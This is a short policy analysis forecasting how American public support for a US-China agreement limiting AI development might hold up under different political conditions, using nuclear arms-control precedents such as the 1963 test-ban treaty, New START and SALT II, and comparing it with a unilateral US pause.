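If the United States and China agreed to mutual limits, and the president and the leaders of both parties supported them, a clear majority of the public would probably keep supporting the agreement through ratification. The test-ban treaty of 1963 is the closest precedent. Support would be less secure if the agreement required a long halt, because people would have more time to notice what they were giving up.

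If the president signed an agreement and much of the other party opposed it, New START would be a better guide. Overall support might hardly change while the gap between the parties grew, and the outcome would depend on a few senators. Support would be higher in polls that mentioned the agreement's purpose than in polls that only named it.

Support for an AI agreement would probably follow the pattern of SALT II if leaders are divided, the text plainly gives up an American lead, and a well-funded group repeats that point for months. Most Americans could still favour limits on AI in general even as opponents of the agreement came to equal or outnumber its supporters. Support would probably fall most if those opponents offered safety standards as an alternative.

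If the United States paused AI development alone, public support would probably start lower than for an agreement and fall faster once people heard that China was continuing. A one-sided AI pause might still have more support at first than a one-sided nuclear freeze did, because some people fear AI itself more than they fear a rival who has it.

A serious AI accident could raise support quickly under any of these conditions. How long the increase lasted would depend on whether an agreement was ready to sign while people were still paying attention, and whether they believed China would keep it.
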